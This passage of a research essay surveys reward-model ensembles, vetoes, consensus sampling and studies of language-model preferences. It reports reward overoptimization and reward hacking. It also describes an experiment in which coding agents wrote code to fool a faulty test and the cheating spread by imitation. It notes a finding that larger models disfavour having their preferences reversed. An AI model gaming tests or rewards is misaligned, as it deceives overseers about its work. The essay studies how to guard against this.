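Applying the veto to each answer blocks the trades that averages allow, but it doesn't protect a committee from its members' errors. Training against a reward model usually improves the answers at first, but eventually the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. The members may share an error and all score the same bad answer highly. If they disagree, the language model may exploit the disagreement by giving answers that one member overrates. Or training may trade one member's losses on some answers for another's gains, so that both members' average scores rise. Only this last case is a merger of the kind Wentworth and Lorell describe.

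To study overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of each answer, but human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized answers against those models, and compared the smaller models' scores with the gold scores. Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it.

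### Ensembles of copies

Coste and colleagues used this set-up to test their ensembles of five copies. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model 1.4 billion, and the reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In one version of the data, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate how often human raters disagree. They optimized with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, here up to 12,500, and the ensemble picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself, here for 3,000 steps.

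With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the worst score or penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization with both kinds of labels, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the worst-score and disagreement-penalty rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

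Coste and colleagues also measured how far the five scores spread apart during training. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when training maximized the mean score, but only by about 20% when it penalized disagreement. This suggests that under the mean, the language model moved towards answers that some member overrated. The members were not trading with each other, because all five estimate the same quality and none gains from another's error.

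Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preference data from human raters. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay faithful to their source. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But on the first two tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. On the Reddit task, agreement also fell as reinforcement learning went on, so a committee that required unanimity would probably have left more and more pairs of answers unranked.

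Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did best. In one test on Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the summary picked by such an ensemble above the original model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

Even in the varied ensembles, every member rewarded some of the same bad habits. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers formatted as lists from about 8% in the human data to about half. Training on the Reddit task doubled the length of the summaries and made them copy more from the original post. Training for faithfulness produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. Giving each member a veto would not prevent these habits, because all the members reward them.

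A rough calculation shows why shared errors matter. Suppose each of five members wrongly approves 5% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five approve about 3 bad answers in 10 million, and a search through 12,500 bad answers has only a 0.4% chance of finding one they all approve. If the members share a blind spot that covers 1% of bad answers, a search through 64 has a 47% chance of finding one, and a search through 12,500 is practically certain to.

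Eisenstein and colleagues also ran into the problem that makes David's 3 points incomparable with John's. Preference data determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. The lowest score in an ensemble is then meaningless. They solved this by training each model so that its scores for each pair of answers add up to about zero. A rule that compares each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt doesn't need this step, because each model's constant cancels out.

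Later research has tried to make ensembles more efficient and more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including reward models that share one network except for the final layer, and models that each add a small trainable module to a common network. It cites a comparison in which the added modules protected better against reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward. Another design averages the parameters of several reward models into a single network, which leaves no committee members to disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) still treats the worst case and the penalized mean as the more effective ways to combine an ensemble.

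### Constraints on different qualities

Committee members can make a real trade only if they measure different things. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two scorers. One measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate average of other text-quality measures stood in for human judgement. When training maximized either score alone, this average rose and then fell, and they call the turning point a "proxy point". Because the scores are correlated, the best pair of proxy points for the two scorers together differed from the proxy points found separately.

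They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each average score to reach its turning point. This worked better than a fixed weighted sum. Treating the turning points as exact targets also held up better when training ran three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% gave worse results. Adding ceilings to an ordinary weighted sum worked less well, which they attribute to unstable training.

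This method guards against a scorer that becomes unreliable, but it still allows exchanges because the constraints apply to averages. The two average scores that Moskovitz and colleagues plot can't show whether any exchange happened. They acknowledge that the theory covers only averages over training, the weakness Li and colleagues address.

*LACONIC* (2026) deliberately builds a trade into training. It rewards good answers while limiting their average length across all prompts, so the model can answer simple arithmetic briefly and use the saved words on mathematical olympiad problems. One can think of the length limit as a committee member that always prefers shorter answers. This member would veto a long proof if it judged each answer separately, but under the average limit it accepts the proof in exchange for short arithmetic answers. The designers set the terms of this trade when they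 chose the limit.

### Committees that decline to answer

Another approach leaves the models unchanged and combines them only when they answer. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) assume that some number s of k models are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random, samples an answer from it, and checks how likely each of the k models was to give that answer. It returns the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all k. If it has returned nothing after R attempts, it declines to answer.

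With s = 1, the rule works like a veto, because the algorithm never returns an answer that one of the models would never give. Suppose one model gives answer A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, while another gives B 80% and C 20%. Each attempt has an 80% chance of producing A or B, which the algorithm always rejects, and a 20% chance of producing C, which it always returns. It returns C within ten attempts with probability 89% and otherwise declines to answer. With s = 2, the algorithm averages the two models, so it never declines and returns A or B 80% of the time. A designer who assumes that more models are safe therefore gives up some of the veto.

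This rule preserves the members' disagreement better than any of the training objectives, because it judges each answer separately and a model gains nothing later by accepting an answer now. Like the ensembles, it doesn't protect against a shared blind spot, since all k models may readily give the same unsafe answer. It also depends on the models participating honestly. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) shows that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the guarantee. The paper's remedy is to record failed attempts and exclude models that look unsafe for a given task, but excluding a model by mistake would remove a useful veto.

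### How to test for a merger

None of these experiments tested whether training turned a committee with vetoes into a single maximizer. Coste's and Eisenstein's reward models all estimated one quality, Moskovitz's constraints allowed exchanges from the start, and Kalai's models don't learn from one another. A suitable test would train a language model against two reward models for different qualities, with a veto on each answer, and collect human ratings of each quality separately. The ratings would help to tell the possible failures apart:

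| Failure | Reward-model scores | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | Both rise | Both fall |
| Exploited slack | One rises much faster than the other | The quality behind the fast-rising score stays flat or falls |
| Real exchange | Each falls on some prompts, but both rise on average | Follow the scores |

At regular intervals, the researchers would offer the model a choice between its draft answer and an alternative that is better on one score and worse on the other. A model that behaves like a committee keeps its draft whichever score the alternative favours, while a merged model consistently accepts some of these swaps. Repeating the test with slightly improved alternatives would show whether a refusal came from a gap in the model's preferences or a tie.

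The researchers could also estimate the weights that the model's choices imply. Under the formula for training with a drift penalty, training changes the log-odds between two answers by (Δr₁ + λΔr₂)/β, where Δr₁ and Δr₂ are the differences in their scores. Two pairs of answers are usually enough to calculate λ and β, and more pairs can test whether the same λ fits all of them. In the earlier four-answer example, the starting model gave all answers equally often and the trained model gave A about five times as often as B. With β = 0.1, this implies λ ≈ 0.68, as expected.

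If λ settles at the same value on very different prompts, the model is acting on one weighted sum. Some behaviour fits no λ. In the same example, A beats the reference if λ is below 4 and B beats it if λ is above 0.25, so at least one of them beats it whatever λ is. A model that prefers the reference to both therefore can't be maximizing a weighted sum. Vetoes and the worst-case rule would both produce this preference, so the test with drafts is still needed to tell them apart.

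For comparison, researchers could train a second model with floors on the average scores, where theory predicts exchanges. If the model with vetoes still made no exchanges long after the second model had started making them, this would be good evidence that vetoes can survive optimization.

### Do models' own preferences become more complete with scale?

A trained model may have complete preferences even if its training target has gaps. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". They were asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, and the researchers recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

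Larger models chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of emerging completeness. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, and cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest ones. A fitted utility function predicted larger models' choices better, and the value these models put on a lottery came closer to the average value of its outcomes. If these trends continue, more capable models will look more like single expected-utility maximizers.

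Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. This matters to designers who want to add preference gaps after training, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that the result doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern holds when choices have consequences. In the study, 20 models chose between two tasks and then did the one they chose. The tasks included Quora questions and samples of professional work. Cycles again became rarer and preferences stronger as capability increased, so the finding that capable models choose more consistently doesn't depend only on hypothetical questions.

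#### Decisiveness and completeness

Decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness. A model that picks each of two options half the time may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them, and a forced choice doesn't let it report either. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a fully rational agent can look irrational when an experimenter makes it choose between options it can't compare. And a model that consistently breaks ties in one direction will look as if it has a preference when it doesn't.

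*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) shows how much the response format can matter. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. The later study also found a ranking when GPT-4o compared 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. That answer could mean indifference or a gap in its preferences, and the study wasn't designed to distinguish them. Asking again with one more life on one side would do so.

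Models may also fail to say so when two options are incomparable. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models descriptions of someone's preferences that didn't settle which of two bundles of goods the person would prefer. In one test, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they answered every question about comparable bundles correctly. The models tended to assume a priority order, in which the most important item decides. The test measured reasoning about someone else's preferences, but a model that does the same when advising a user would complete that user's preferences without telling them.

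Economists sometimes use "completeness" to mean something different. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a completeness index as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu, so a model that always chose at random from the menu would get a perfect score.

#### Improving one option at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closest to a sweetening test. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Models then compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. If an outcome gets better, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it, so its choice rate should rise or stay level from one version to the next. These are the shares of comparisons in which three models from the GPT-5.4 family passed at every step:

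| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Giving a model time to reason helped more than making it larger, and the middle-sized model did best, which counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole comparison, and it doesn't directly measure gaps. A model with a gap that survived all the improvements would have a true choice rate near 50% at every step, but sampling noise could easily make it fail. Ajayi and colleagues limited this noise by setting the models to give nearly the same answer every time. Counting the comparisons that stay near 50% throughout would show how many gaps the models have.

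A utility function that predicts a model's choices well may still have little influence on what the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utility functions to seven models and predicted 94.4% of new choices correctly on average. Each model was then told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, abstract, report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The merger argument relies on members, or a designer, caring enough about missed gains to change the committee. These models ranked outcomes consistently, but their rankings had no detectable effect on the quality of their work.

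Ranking options is also different from valuing them on a consistent scale. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should match the payment that would make the person willing to swap one item for the other. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the answers.

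There is good evidence that larger models make fewer cyclic choices, but much weaker evidence that their preferences are becoming complete. The DReST experiments show that training can also push models away from reliable choices. None of these studies offers models a "can't decide" option and then checks whether they still choose it when one of the alternatives is made slightly better.

### Members that copy one another

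Members of a committee may also stop objecting because they imitate each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents were given programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. They could report the test or break their instructions by writing code to fool it.

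When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them cheated. Agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those who started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

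This is imitation rather than bargaining, because no agent gave up an objection in return for a concession, and a cheat could spread even when its author gained nothing from it. In one experiment, 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat listed in the record as their own earlier attempt, so they had no one to bargain with. Vaid suggests that the other agents take the accepted cheat as permission and also learn from it a method that works.

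For a committee, the effect could still resemble a merger. If each member approves whatever the others have approved, the vetoes disappear and the committee acts on a single ranking. But members agree to merge because each expects to gain from giving up its veto, while members that copy each other may all end up worse off. Agents can also discourage each other from cheating. When one honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, the number of cheaters fell from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Warnings helped much less once the record contained an accepted cheat.

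### Making the vetoes last

A designer who wants to keep the vetoes has to apply them to each answer and accept lower average scores. The designer also has to decide what happens when members disagree, because a system that must always answer will still give some answer. Kalai's algorithm declines to answer, and a system that edits a draft can leave it unchanged.

Committee members need to make different mistakes. Eisenstein's results suggest using reward models with separate pretraining, which is expensive, and even those shared several flaws. Models from different developers, trained on different human data, may make more varied mistakes, but the correlated errors of the nine judges described earlier suggest that developers should measure this. If the members are language models, each should judge an answer before it sees the others' verdicts. Vaid's agents copied approvals while writing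 code, so researchers still need to check whether judges do so as readily.

Limiting optimization protects against the errors that remain. Developers can penalize drift from the starting model, search through fewer candidate answers, or stop when scores reach the level at which they no longer track quality. Finding that level requires human ratings or some other trusted measure, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they tried need at least some access to such a measure. Collecting separate ratings for each aspect of quality would also show whether the optimizer had started to accept losses for one member in exchange for gains for another.
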